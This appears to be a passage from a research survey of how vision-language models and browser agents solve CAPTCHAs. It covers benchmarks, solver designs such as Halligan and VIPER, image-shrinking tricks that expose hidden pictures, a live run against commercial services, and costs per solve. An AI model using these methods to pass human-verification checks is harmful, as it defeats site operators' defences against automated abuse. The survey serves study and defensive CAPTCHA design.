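*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) already uses such videos as CAPTCHAs. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of newer models on motion alone. It contains 600 three-second puzzles, each with six answer options. A third of the puzzles hide four characters, a third a rotating object, and a third a moving person shown only as a few points of light. The background dots also drift in every puzzle.

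People answered 99.6% of the puzzles correctly. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted them in a live browser and scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, while guessing gives 16.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 20.8% in its native computer-use mode.

A browser agent works from screenshots and may see only a few moments of a three-second video, so Zhang and colleagues also gave the models ten frames per second without a browser. The best score was 20.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash. Ten frames per second is still a low rate. People who watched SpookyBench videos at that rate could read only 35.8% of the words. Those were different videos, but the comparison suggests that sampling had already removed part of the signal before the models received the frames.

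Zhang and colleagues then removed the background dots and left everything else the same. In the browser, GPT-5.4 rose to 61.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 68.0%, and most of the models read the characters almost perfectly. This shows they could operate the page and recognize the text. It is only weak evidence about whether they can use motion, because without the background a single frame is enough to read the characters.

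By contrast, no model in the browser identified more than 29.5% of the actions shown by points of light, even when nothing hid the points. People identified all of the actions. Because the models' difficulty remained when the figure was visible, it is closer to a real gap in ability than their difficulty with the hidden characters.

Models also have trouble with motion in videos without any camouflage. In a test from *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people identified which of six camera movements a video showed 98% of the time, while the eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%. In *TimeBlind* (2026), a benchmark of closely matched video pairs, GPT-5 gained only 3.3 points from extra frames or reasoning time. Access to the video is evidently not enough if a model has not learned to interpret movement.

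Neither Upadhyay and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues let their models run code, so their scores don't measure what an agent could do with a recording of the puzzle and a Python interpreter. Comparing frames takes only a few lines of code, and current models can write far longer programs. The agent would still have to capture frames quickly enough and realize that it should compare them.

### IllusionCAPTCHA

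In *IllusionCAPTCHA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe a CAPTCHA that hides its answer in a still picture. They start with a base image of either a simple word, such as "sun", or something well known, such as the Eiffel Tower, and choose an unrelated scene, such as a huge forest. An image generator then draws the forest so that its light and dark areas follow the base image. The result looks like a forest up close, but the word or tower becomes easier to see from a distance or with half-closed eyes.

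Ding and colleagues set the strength of the effect to 1.5, which they considered best for human viewers. They generated 50 versions of each picture and kept the one that a similarity measure rated least like the base image, assuming that programs would find it hardest. This method selects for difficulty without relying on the errors of one particular VLM.

The test-taker chooses among four descriptions, one of the hidden content and three of the visible scene. The designers make the three wrong descriptions long and detailed because models tend to describe pictures that way. They also ask for the "true and detailed" answer to make the wrong descriptions more attractive.

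GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could not name the hidden content in any of 30 pictures. When given four options, each chose the bait option every time, on both attempts. A model guessing at random would have passed a quarter of the puzzles, so the bait made the models do worse than chance.

A solver could also answer correctly without detecting the hidden picture, because three of the options describe the forest and the solver could pick the one that doesn't. A designer could prevent this by adding wrong answers that name other hidden objects, but the bait would then be only one of several wrong options.

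The human results come from small groups. Ten people recognized 83% of the hidden words and 88% of the hidden images. In a separate trial, 20 of 23 people passed on the first attempt and two more on the second. Participants failed mainly because they recognized a television character but did not know its name.

Ding and colleagues present this as an improvement on existing CAPTCHAs because only 30% of participants in their earlier questionnaire passed an image CAPTCHA on the first attempt. But Searles and colleagues measured 71% to 81% on such puzzles with a far larger group. The low figure may reflect the questionnaire, which allowed one minute per puzzle, more than the difficulty of ordinary image grids.

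### Making hidden pictures visible to a model

Yuekang Li, one of IllusionCAPTCHA's designers, expected AI to get better at such tests, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Generated Optical Illusion Test Could Replace CAPTCHAs* (2025). Four months after the design appeared, other researchers published a way to help existing models see similar hidden pictures by shrinking the images.

In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) hid words and objects in 112 pictures with the same kind of generator. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, recognized at most 5.4% of either type. Telling a model what was hidden and asking whether it was there raised the best result only to 10.7%. Li and colleagues then shrank the pictures to 32 to 128 pixels, and the same models recognized 91% to 100%. Adjusting brightness and contrast to imitate squinting almost never worked.

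Shrinking works because the hidden shape is large and the details that disguise it are small. Suppose a letter is 300 pixels tall in a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture, and the model uses 32 by 32 pixel patches. The letter spans nine or ten rows of patches, and each patch mostly shows leaves and branches. Shrinking the picture to 96 by 96 pixels merges the leaves into areas of light and dark and makes the letter 28 pixels tall, small enough to fit into one patch.

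The method works less well when the hidden picture is fainter or contains no letters. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 6,000 pictures at three strengths. They also trained a small neural network to reconstruct the hidden image, which a VLM then had to identify. The table gives results at strength 1.5, nominally the same strength as in IllusionCAPTCHA. The VLM was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and it had to answer without a list of options.

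| What the model receives | Hidden outlines | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Picture shrunk to 40 pixels | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Original and three blurred versions | 40.1% | 80.2% |
| Image reconstructed by the trained network | 65.6% | 75.1% |

Plain image processing easily recovers words, while outlines benefit from a network trained for the purpose. That network adds only about 7 milliseconds per picture on a data-center chip. Neither group tested its method on IllusionCAPTCHA's own puzzles, and strength settings may not be quite equivalent across generators. However, an attacker would have an easier task than the one in the table, because IllusionCAPTCHA supplies the correct answer as one of four options.

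A site could respond by changing how it makes the pictures. When Liu and colleagues tested their network on pictures from a generator with a different control component, its accuracy on outlines fell to 4.8%. Blurring the pictures, which requires no training, still gave 22.6%. A new generator can make a solver trained on the old one less accurate, at least until the attacker collects new examples, but it protects less against a method that only blurs or shrinks the picture.

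## One solver facing 26 CAPTCHA formats

Switching to a different CAPTCHA format used to be a cheap and effective defence for websites, because most solvers could handle only one. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still works against a VLM. They built Halligan, which they describe as the first general solver for visual CAPTCHAs, and ran it on 26 formats without training it on any of them.

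### Why switching formats was cheap

A specialised solver needs labelled examples of the puzzle it attacks. If a website stops asking visitors to pick out buses in a grid and instead asks them to turn a picture of an animal upright, an attacker with a good bus detector has to collect the new puzzles, label them and train another network before getting past the website. The CAPTCHA vendor only has to write one new puzzle generator to protect all of its customers.

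Even a new object class can stop a solver such as Plesner and colleagues' classifier. Specialised solvers are also unlikely to transfer between vendors. *Oedipus* (Deng, Ou and colleagues, 2024) found little overlap between different vendors' reasoning puzzles, and some vendors have patented their designs.

Vendors still make this argument. In February 2026, hCaptcha claimed that its challenges "evolve in lockstep" with AI, according to a United Nations University article.

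The defence works only if a solver has to learn each new format from scratch. A general VLM has already learned to recognize animals, follow instructions and tell whether a picture is upright, so it may not need any examples of the new puzzle.

### A puzzle as a search problem

Halligan is software built around GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 VLM. It treats every puzzle as a search for the action whose result best satisfies the instruction. GPT-4o first infers what the solved puzzle should look like. The software then identifies the parts of the puzzle and the actions a visitor can take on each, such as clicking it, dragging it or swapping it with another. It then explores possible actions and uses GPT-4o to judge which result comes closest to the goal.

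Let A be the set of possible actions, s(a) the state of the puzzle after action a, and f(s) a score for how well state s satisfies the instruction. The solver searches for the action a in A that maximizes f(s(a)).

The same procedure covers two puzzles that look very different. For the animal puzzle, A is the set of angles to which the picture can turn, and f measures how upright the animal looks. For a grid of nine photographs, A contains all 2⁹ = 512 selections of tiles, and f measures how well a selection matches "every picture that contains a bus". A solver can judge each tile separately, so nine judgements are enough.

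Halligan needs no training for each format because GPT-4o supplies the general knowledge and most visual CAPTCHAs use only a few kinds of action. A format can therefore be new as a whole even though all of its parts are familiar. Halligan still does some work for each format, but it does so automatically. According to the artifact appendix by Teoh and colleagues, it writes one program per format and reuses it for every instance.

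The project's overview page, also titled *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, lists two kinds of puzzle that do not fit this scheme well. Halligan fixes the set of possible actions at the start, so it struggles with pictures that change by themselves, such as the moving dots in SpookyBench. It also lacks the specialised knowledge for some puzzles, like the chess puzzles on lichess.org, which call for a chess engine.

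### Results on the benchmark

Teoh and colleagues built working copies of 26 commercial CAPTCHAs, with 100 puzzles of each type. The solver, Halligan, completed 1,577 of the 2,600 puzzles (60.7%), including at least one of every type. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that Halligan's rate was 68.0% on reCAPTCHA v2, the version with image grids.

Salman and Bicakci also report a median time of 21.8 seconds per puzzle and a cost of $2.40 per 100 solutions. The project's results page, *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, lists shorter medians of 4.5 seconds to compose a solution and 6.3 seconds to carry it out. The 21.8-second figure may include other steps or apply only to reCAPTCHA. Either way, Halligan is about as fast as people, who take 3.1 to 42 seconds depending on the puzzle.

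The novelty of the rules explains few of the 1,023 failures, since Halligan misinterpreted the instruction in fewer than 4% of them. In 48%, GPT-4o misjudged the candidate solutions and the search ended on a poor one. Another 21% began with errors by other vision software, such as the object detector. The remaining 27% were near misses, such as one wrong letter or a slider a few pixels off. Counting all the near misses as correct would raise the success rate to 71%.

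The type of action made a large difference. PaperTrace's *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, a summary of the paper of the same name, reports that the solver averaged 65% on clicking, swapping or pointing puzzles, but only 29% on dragging or sliding ones. A click can land anywhere on the right tile, while a slider often has to stop within a few pixels of one position.

Teoh and colleagues also tried to disrupt Halligan without changing the puzzle format, by adding noise, blur, distracting banners and misleading text. These changes lowered success rates by 15.4% to 49.6%, which Salman and Bicakci treat as percentage points. According to PaperTrace, text in the picture lowered success rates most, because GPT-4o followed it even when it was irrelevant to the puzzle. When Halligan filtered its input first, rates recovered to between 56.5% and 85.4%. The upper figure is well above Halligan's overall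 average, so these percentages may be relative to its undisturbed performance, or the test may have used easier puzzles.

In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, another group (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) later ran the published version of Halligan on the same 26 formats and got a much lower average, about 39%. Scores on individual formats ranged from 0% to 100%, with nine below 10% and six at 79% or higher. Differences in the software, the time limits or GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI has updated several times, could explain part of the gap. On the same formats, GPT-5.4 averaged 41% and Gemini 3 Flash 46% without a purpose-built solver.

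### Formats met after the solver was built

The 26 formats are not a strict test of how the solver handles new formats. Teoh and colleagues developed Halligan and the benchmark together, so they may have designed the solver's tools for the puzzles they had collected. Chen and colleagues describe Halligan as explicitly designed for these CAPTCHA types. GPT-4o may also have seen pictures of popular CAPTCHAs in its training data.

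A 30-day live test is better evidence. Teoh and colleagues had Halligan work on 2Captcha, a service that pays people to solve CAPTCHAs for its customers. Halligan attempted 3,000 puzzles, and the CAPTCHA services accepted 2,117 of its answers, or 70.6%. The project's page on this test, *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, counts 26 types of puzzle, 17 of which were not in the benchmark. It attributes all 17 to four services: Prosopo, Amazon, XCaptcha and 2Captcha itself.

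The table gives PaperTrace's results for the seven services with the most puzzles.

| Service | Puzzles | Solved | Types in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 549 | 94.4% | no |
| Prosopo | 652 | 85.9% | no |
| 2Captcha | 672 | 74.1% | no |
| hCaptcha | 250 | 78.8% | yes |
| reCAPTCHA | 181 | 71.8% | yes |
| Arkose | 218 | 33.0% | yes |
| GeeTest | 390 | 25.4% | yes |

Halligan solved 84% of the puzzles from the three new services and 48% of those from the four familiar ones. Amazon may not count as new, because the benchmark also contains an Amazon puzzle and the live ones may have been variants of a format that Teoh and colleagues already knew. Without Amazon, the rate for the new services is 80%.

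The new services probably used easier puzzles, so this doesn't mean that novelty helps. Any difficulty that novelty added was small compared with the differences between services' puzzles. Halligan did worst on two services it had encountered before, GeeTest and Arkose.

Arkose and GeeTest also protect important websites. Every Arkose puzzle in the test whose destination Teoh and colleagues could identify came from one of the 2,000 most popular domains, and GeeTest's customers included many finance and cryptocurrency sites. The average solve rate over all puzzles therefore overstates the danger to some of the sites that attackers care about most. However, a low solve rate protects a site only if the site limits repeated attempts.

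Halligan did much worse on seven formats that Chen and colleagues designed, averaging 25%. They modelled these on common commercial CAPTCHAs, but used their own generator and varied the layout, colors and pictures. Halligan solved 64% of the image grids and a little over 40% of the two kinds of distorted text. It scored 14% when it had to click a named icon among others, 8% when it had to go through several pages to find the right picture, and 2% on the two formats that required dragging.

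The rules of these puzzles are as simple as those in the live test, so unfamiliar rules probably don't explain the low scores. Imprecise dragging, a weakness Halligan showed on the original benchmark, could explain the low scores on the drag puzzles, but not on the icon puzzle, which requires only a click. Halligan may also have had trouble separating small icons from a busy background, since its vision software has to find the parts of a puzzle before the search can begin.

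### Two solvers with a narrower range

Oedipus, the solver by Deng and colleagues, breaks a reasoning puzzle into steps that a VLM can do reliably. When the researchers first gave puzzles in five commercial formats directly to the models, GPT-4 solved 16.5% and Gemini 12.0%. The models found objects by a single property 80.8% of the time, but by two or more properties only 25.0% of the time. If errors were independent, two single-property searches in a row would succeed about 65% of the time, far more often than one combined search. Oedipus uses a small programming language that permits only one property per search. To find the 0 that faces the same way as a yellow W, for example, it finds all the zeros, finds the W, determines the W's direction, and then looks for a zero with that direction. Oedipus solved 63.5% of puzzles in four formats, for $3.10 or more per 100. It solved 44.1% in two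 formats from late 2023, which Deng and colleagues had not used to develop the language.

In *VIPER Strike*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) give more of the visual work to specialised software. Their solver, VIPER, solves puzzles that ask the visitor to click the object that fits a description, such as the item to the left of a small gray cube. A detector trained on 1,200 labelled pictures lists each object's shape, color, orientation and position. Other software narrows the list to the objects relevant to the question, and a language model picks one. GPT-4o alone solved 7% to 31% of the puzzles, depending on the provider. With the full list of objects it solved 62% to 77%, and with the complete system 86% to 98%. The complete system averaged 93.2% over six providers, about the same as the ten people in the study. But the detector has only 91 labels and was trained on pictures from the same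 six providers, so the study tests new instances of familiar puzzles. Qi and colleagues expect the success rate to fall when a puzzle contains shapes the detector has no label for.

Qi and colleagues also reworded the questions without changing the pictures or answers, for example by replacing "red" with "scarlet" or describing an object indirectly. The strongest combination of changes lowered the success rate by 8 points for VIPER and by 20 for their own version of Oedipus. They did not test whether people could still answer the reworded questions easily.

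The solvers achieve high accuracy by handling fewer formats. On puzzles from the Chinese company Tencent, VIPER scored 97% and Oedipus 70% in Qi and colleagues' tests, while Halligan scored 8% in a later test by Chen and colleagues. The two groups used different samples, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. VIPER's detector was made for scenes of this kind, while Halligan analyzes them with general tools. But VIPER cannot move a slider or rotate a picture.

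### What a new format still costs an attacker

A vendor can no longer rely on a new format to reduce a solver's success rate to zero. Halligan solved some puzzles in every format of its own benchmark, and most of the puzzles from services that were new to it. Attackers no longer have to collect and label examples of each new format, which was the main expense that made it worthwhile for vendors to switch formats.

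But a low success rate can still make an attack impractical. Suppose each attempt costs 2.4 cents, based on the reported $2.40 per 100. A solved puzzle would cost about 3.5 cents on reCAPTCHA, where Halligan succeeded 68.0% of the time, and $1.20 on Chen and colleagues' slider, where it succeeded 2% of the time. Each solved slider would also take an average of 50 attempts, which a website could easily notice.

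Switching to a new CAPTCHA format therefore still helps if it requires something that current solvers do badly. The vendor has to test for this, because a puzzle can look unusual and still be easy for a VLM. *COGNITION* (2025), an evaluation of seven models on 18 types of real CAPTCHA, also found a stable gap between types that models could solve and types that remained difficult.

Attackers can train a model on imitations of the difficult puzzles. Chen and colleagues used their seven formats to generate about 160,000 training examples, some of which showed how to recover from a mistake. They then trained Qwen3-VL-32B, an open VLM, and tested it on the 26 commercial formats without further training. Its success rate on GeeTest's slider rose from 16% to 80%, and its average over all 26 formats rose by 11 points. The training puzzles included a slider, so the format was not completely new to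 the model, but it had not been trained on GeeTest's version. Some solvers also learn from the puzzles they attempt while in use.

Training did not help on every format. In GeeTest's Gobang format, the visitor lines up five identical items. The model solved 1% of these puzzles before training and none afterwards. Halligan, with an older VLM, solved 36% of them, but only 16% of GeeTest's slider puzzles. An attacker can use whichever solver is better for each format. In Chen and colleagues' results, this would raise the average to 53%, from 39% for Halligan alone and 43% for the trained model alone, and the lowest score on any format from zero to 12%.

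## Open CaptchaWorld: twenty puzzle formats and how soon they fell

Halligan was built to solve CAPTCHAs, but many agents encounter them only while doing other tasks, such as shopping for a customer. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such general agents on 225 puzzles in 20 formats. Other researchers have since tested most of these formats with newer models and other software. Their results roughly show how long each format lasted after the benchmark appeared in May 2025.

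### Twenty formats in a live browser

Open CaptchaWorld grew out of work on a shopping agent. In MBZUAI's *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, Luo recalls that the agent could handle complex requests but kept getting stuck at login or checkout, where it would fail the CAPTCHA, refresh the page and fail again. Major tests of web agents did not reveal this problem because they left out pages with CAPTCHAs.

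Commercial puzzles are proprietary, so Luo and colleagues made their own, with pictures by human designers or GPT-4o. They left out distorted text and plain image classification as too easy. The remaining formats include tasks such as adding up dice, holding down a button, and placing a dot at the end of a car's route. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles.

Nine models attempted the puzzles zero-shot in Browser Use, an open-source harness for web agents. OpenAI's o3 did best with 40%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 25%, and the other six scored between 5% and 20%.

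These percentages are rough because each run included only one puzzle per format. o3's score of 40% means it solved 8 puzzles out of 20, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The published results by format also show o3 solving only seven formats, not eight. Those results are more useful for comparing the formats.

| Models that solved the format | Formats |
|---|---|
| All nine | Select Animal |
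| Six | Image Recognition, Image Matching, Object Match |
| Three | Patch Select |
| Two | Bingo, Path Finder |
| One | Rotation Match, Dart Count, Unusual Detection, Hold Button |
| None | Dice Count, Geometry Click, Slide Puzzle, Coordinates, Place Dot, Connect Icon, Click Order, Misleading Click, Pick Area |

The agents were also expensive. One pass through the 20 formats with o3 cost $66.40, or about $8 per solved puzzle. *COGNITION* cites prices of 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle for human solving services, so an attacker in 2025 had little reason to use o3 instead.

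### Counting the steps in a puzzle

Luo and colleagues wanted to compare the difficulty of very different puzzles. They define a puzzle's reasoning depth as the smallest number of basic steps that lead to a solution. The steps come from a checklist that covers seeing, deciding, acting with the mouse or keyboard, and noticing changes on the page. For a puzzle T, the depth is

D(T) = Σᵢ 1[sᵢ ∈ S_T],

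where S_T is the set of steps that T requires. The bracket equals 1 if step sᵢ belongs to that set and 0 otherwise, so the formula simply counts the required steps.

Clicking a fox among other animals has a depth of 2: finding the fox and clicking it. In a Click Order puzzle, a small reference picture shows a duck, an umbrella, a key and a tree, and the visitor must click those icons in the same order in a larger picture. A human annotator counted three steps: reading the order, finding the icons, and clicking them in sequence before submitting. For another puzzle of this format, o3 counted five: recognizing the icons, memorizing their order, planning the clicks, making the clicks, and checking the page after each one. Human counts averaged 2.94 across the benchmark.

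Luo and colleagues conclude that models overthink, splitting a task into small parts that people handle without noticing. But they had asked o3 to estimate the depth using a checklist, so its longer list is weak evidence of how it would solve the puzzle.

The count also depends on how finely someone divides the task. A literal reading of the checklist could give ten steps for the duck puzzle: one to read the reference picture, one to memorize it, four to recognize the icons and four to click them. Reasoning depth also does not measure precision. Click Order has an almost average depth, but none of the nine models solved it.

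### What stopped the agents

o3 failed in several ways. In Place Dot, it correctly decided to put the dot at the end of the car's route but kept clicking near the middle. In Slide Puzzle, it understood the goal but couldn't work out a precise enough drag. In an Object Match puzzle, it relied on the names of image files and on text in the page's code instead of comparing the pictures.

The harness probably contributed to these failures. File names could mislead o3 only because Browser Use gave it access to them. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds that actions in Browser Use often refer to a numbered element of the page, such as a button, instead of a position on the screen. This method is poorly suited to a puzzle whose answer is a spot in a picture. Six of the nine formats that no model solved require clicking on such a spot or dragging a piece.

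Zhang and colleagues point to similar results on MirrorCAPTCHA, a 2026 benchmark with 1,000 puzzles in 18 formats, modelled on those on real websites. Every agent that ran in Browser Use scored 0% on six of the formats.

Results without a browser also suggest that the harness mattered. Song, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under Vision*, showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the pictures and asked it for click coordinates. It solved 60% of Geometry Click puzzles and 55% of Click Order puzzles. The same model had failed both formats in Browser Use, but it had only one try at each. A model with these success rates would fail both about 18% of the time, so the failures could have been bad luck.

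Song and colleagues' main test is CAPTCHA-X, a set of 1,839 puzzles from real websites in seven categories. They compared how models did when giving only coordinates and when first writing out their reasoning step by step. Writing out the steps improved accuracy by 38.75% relative to the starting level, which was often very low. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, rose from an average of 60% to 67%, and Claude Opus 4 rose from 11% to 21%.

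They then built an agent around o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that divides a puzzle among several model calls. One call determines whether the puzzle is a grid. If it is, another call writes out its contents as rows of symbols; otherwise, a different call locates the objects in the picture. Further calls check the reasoning and turn it into clicks. The agent averaged 83.9% on CAPTCHA-X, counting the better of its two versions in each category.

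The agent scored 100% on Geometry Click, 90% on Select Animal and 85% on Click Order, three Open CaptchaWorld formats that Song and colleagues had not included in CAPTCHA-X. All nine models tested in May 2025 had failed Geometry Click and Click Order. The agent achieved its scores five months later, using models from that test.

### Why Bingo fell

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues, including Luo and several of his co-authors, published new results for some of the old formats to justify replacing them with the 27 formats of their Next-Gen CAPTCHAs. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved Select Animal every time, as expected, since all nine models tested in 2025 had solved it. They also solved 80% to 90% of Bingo puzzles, a format that only two of the nine earlier models had solved.

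In a Bingo puzzle, the visitor has to swap two pictures in a grid to complete a line. Liu and colleagues followed Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork, using Claude Opus 4.5, as it solved one of these puzzles. The agent took a screenshot and wrote down the contents of the grid row by row. It then went through possible swaps until it found one that completed a row, clicked the two cells, and pressed the button to swap and submit.

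Suppose the pictures in a small grid are A A B in the top row, C A B in the middle and B C C at the bottom. Swapping the B in the top row with the A in the center makes the top row A A A. A grid of nine cells has only 36 possible swaps, and once the model has written the grid as text, it can test each one without looking at the image again. The page also shows the effect of each action, so the agent can notice a wrong click before it submits.

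Liu and colleagues argue that agents can reliably solve any puzzle that reduces to a small search of this kind, including puzzles about matching icons, counting and simple arithmetic. But the search depends on how accurately the model reads the picture. Models fail at GeeTest's Gobang, which also requires a line of matching pieces, in much the same way as they fail at Bingo. Song and colleagues found that models sometimes mistook its five-by-five board for a three-by-three or eight-by-eight grid. Even their agent solved only 67% of the Gobang puzzles, its lowest score in any category.

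Liu and colleagues also ran an agent with Gemini 3 Flash on the older formats, and it tended to do worse on formats where it produced more reasoning. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helps, because they also found that models write more about harder puzzles. Reasoning can improve a model's chances on each puzzle and still be longest on the formats with the lowest scores.

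### Formats that held longer

*COGNITION* covers 18 of the 20 formats, all except Hold Button and Slide Puzzle. The models it tested had no browser; they received the pictures and the instruction, and replied with a number, a choice or the coordinates of a click. GPT-5 scored highest, at 60.7%.

Eleven formats had an average success rate above 40%. At 40%, a solver with three independent attempts succeeds at least once 78% of the time. The eleven include Misleading Click, Coordinates and Connect Icon, which no agent had solved in May 2025. Geometry Click averaged about 30%. The other six formats were below 20%: Patch Select, Rotation Match, Click Order, Pick Area, Place Dot and Dice Count.

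Most of the easier formats only require the model to recognize something and choose among a few options. The harder ones require it to give an exact position, count correctly, or match several objects to the right places. *COGNITION* also lists consistency across frames as an obstacle, although its puzzles are static images.

GPT-5's explanations often sounded right when its answers were wrong. In one Place Dot puzzle, it described following a green path from the car to the other end, then gave a position more than 700 pixels from the target. The model had lost track of the path, much as Gemini 3 Pro did with the tangled lines in BabyVision, because the error was too large to be just an imprecise click.

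In a Dice Count puzzle, GPT-5 correctly stated that it should count only the top faces. It listed a subtotal for each of six panels and correctly added them up to 92, but the right answer was 69. *COGNITION* suggests that the model probably counted some side faces as top faces, counted some dice twice, or misread numbers. In four such examples, its totals were too high by 9 to 26.

Unfamiliarity explains some of these failures better than others. After seeing two solved examples of each format, GPT-5 improved from 0% to 50% on Rotation Match and from 10% to 25% on Click Order, but it solved none of the puzzles in the other four formats. In Patch Select, the examples misled GPT-5, which described the example picture instead of the one it was supposed to search. The scores with examples are all multiples of 25%, which suggests the experiment used very few puzzles per format.

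Remembering earlier failures did not help much either. In another experiment, GPT-5 could see its previous answers and whether they were wrong, but not why. On nine difficult types of puzzle, it succeeded within three attempts 24.4% of the time, compared with about 21.0% expected from independent attempts.

The difficulty of a format also depends on the solver and on how strictly the test marks answers. GPT-5 solved 10% of Click Order puzzles in *COGNITION*, while Song and colleagues' agent, which used separate calls to locate the icons, solved 85%. Marking may also have differed, since CAPTCHA-X accepts a click anywhere on the target, while *COGNITION* describes a fixed radius. But a looser rule would not have made all of GPT-5's answers correct, because some of its clicks in one puzzle landed as much as 300 pixels away. The agent's results cast doubt on *COGNITION*'s assumption that better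 software cannot help a model that fails to find the target on its own.

*COGNITION* also made an easy format difficult. In its new version of Select Animal, the solver has to click every visible eye of the animal, to within 15 pixels, instead of choosing a tile. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved more than 90% of the original puzzles but solved none of the new ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 23.3% of them. When an animal appeared in profile, models often clicked where they expected a second eye, an error similar to counting four legs on a five-legged dog. *COGNITION* argues that people would find the task natural, but the published comparison includes only models.

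### The same difficulties in commercial puzzles

Luo and colleagues designed their own puzzles, so their formats might be unrepresentative. For *CAPTURE*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) collected 61,464 CAPTCHAs of 25 types from 31 vendors. They tested eleven models, most older than those in *COGNITION*. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, averaging 47% across the 25 types. People scored between 87% and almost 100% on each type.

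The models averaged only 24% on sixteen-square reCAPTCHA grids, and almost all of them treated the picture as if it had nine squares. Zhang and Zhou infer that nine-square grids are much more common in the training data. If so, the models failed because they were trained on so many nine-square grids that they misread sixteen-square ones, not because image grids were absent from their training.

Zhang and Zhou then cropped the instruction out of the picture and told the models to reread both parts and describe what they saw. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average rose to 57%. On slider puzzles, the average for all models rose from 11% to 80%, the largest gain for any puzzle type. But the models only had to describe where the slider should go, so the result doesn't show that they could have moved it there. On jigsaw puzzles, the average rose only from 1% to 12%.

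The dice puzzles in *CAPTURE* were much easier than Dice Count, probably because of the answer format. Zhang and Zhou asked a yes-or-no question, whether the dice added up to a given number. The models averaged 50%, the same as guessing, and 82% with the additional prompts. A vendor can remove the benefit of guessing by asking for the total instead, without changing the picture.

### New puzzles and a trained model

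By September 2026, general models had improved on the 20 formats but still fell well short of people. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang and colleagues tested them on 200 new puzzles for each format. The models received plain screenshots and could click, drag or hold the mouse button anywhere on the screen. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 49.4% and 69.2%, while two people averaged 94.1%. These scores are not directly comparable with the 40% from 2025 because the puzzles and harness had changed. OpenAI also had a newer model than GPT-5.4 by then.

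Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 600 puzzles from each format. Its success rate rose from 11.4% to 70.5%, slightly above the best of the three commercial models. They then trained it on more puzzles by rewarding correct or nearly correct answers, which raised the rate to 71.7%.

The low score before training came mostly from trouble submitting answers, not from poor vision. The untrained model averaged 56.6% on the four formats that submit an answer automatically. On the other 16, where it had to press a button to submit, it never scored above 0.5%. A tester who looked only at the overall score could easily have concluded that the model did not understand the pictures.

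After the first stage of training, the model solved at least 90% of the puzzles in eight formats, and it matched or beat the two people in four formats. With five attempts per puzzle, its overall success rate was 86.0%. Four formats accounted for three fifths of the remaining gap to human performance.

The test puzzles came from the same process as the training puzzles, so they were new instances of formats the model had practiced. The first stage of training used 12,000 examples across all 20 formats. Zhang and colleagues have released the data and the trained model.

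## Next-Gen CAPTCHAs: 27 formats designed to stop agents

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced the formats of Open CaptchaWorld with 27 new ones, called Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, which they designed to stop agents that operate a browser. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, while the best of six models solved 5.9%.

Novelty may explain this gap, but so could the study's design. Liu and colleagues kept only formats that a particular model had already failed, and they ran all six models in the same harness.

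### Five weaknesses of agents

Liu and colleagues describe solving a puzzle as a loop between an agent and a web page. At each step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, which consists of a screenshot, a list of elements it can interact with, and a few facts such as the page's address. It then updates its working memory:

xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here xₜ is the agent's memory before the step, rₜ is any reasoning it does, and U is how the model combines these with the observation. The agent then acts, and the loop repeats.

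An agent can go wrong at any point in the loop. Liu and colleagues drew on earlier research to choose five weaknesses, and designed each format to target at least one of them. The table shows their example format for each weakness.

| Weakness | Format | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the structure of a scene | Mirror | Select the mirror images that do not match a reference picture |
| Combining evidence over time | Structure From Motion | Select the animations whose dots move like the same solid object |
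| Counting exactly | Hole Counting | Count the holes in a set of shapes |
| Remembering intermediate results | Box Folding | Choose the cube that a flat pattern folds into |
| Turning a decision into the right action | Static Jigsaw | Drag the pieces of a picture into place |

In Hole Counting, a capital B has two holes, an A has one and a C has none, so a model that overlooks a narrow gap in an outline gets the total wrong and fails. In Box Folding, the solver has to remember which sides of the cube are already in place while folding the next one. In Static Jigsaw, an agent that knows where every piece belongs can still fail if it can't drag the pieces there.

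Ten of the 27 formats are animations. Six of these hide shapes or text in moving dots, as SpookyBench does.

### Answers known in advance

For 25 of the formats, a program generates each puzzle together with its answer. In Dice Roll Path, for example, the visitor sees a die and a path, and has to work out which number will be on top after the die rolls to the end of the path.

Suppose the die starts with 1 on top, 2 facing north and 3 facing east. Opposite faces add up to seven, so 5 faces south, 4 faces west and 6 is on the bottom. Rolling the die east brings up the 4, then rolling it north brings up the 5, and rolling it east again brings up the 6. The generator picks a random start and path, does this calculation, and stores the result as the correct answer.

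Nobody has to label these puzzles, and a website can't run out of them. The other two formats, Mirror and Shadow Plausible, use pictures people prepared by hand. In Shadow Plausible, the visitor picks out the pictures whose shadows are physically possible. The test set contains only 11 Mirror and 8 Shadow Plausible puzzles.

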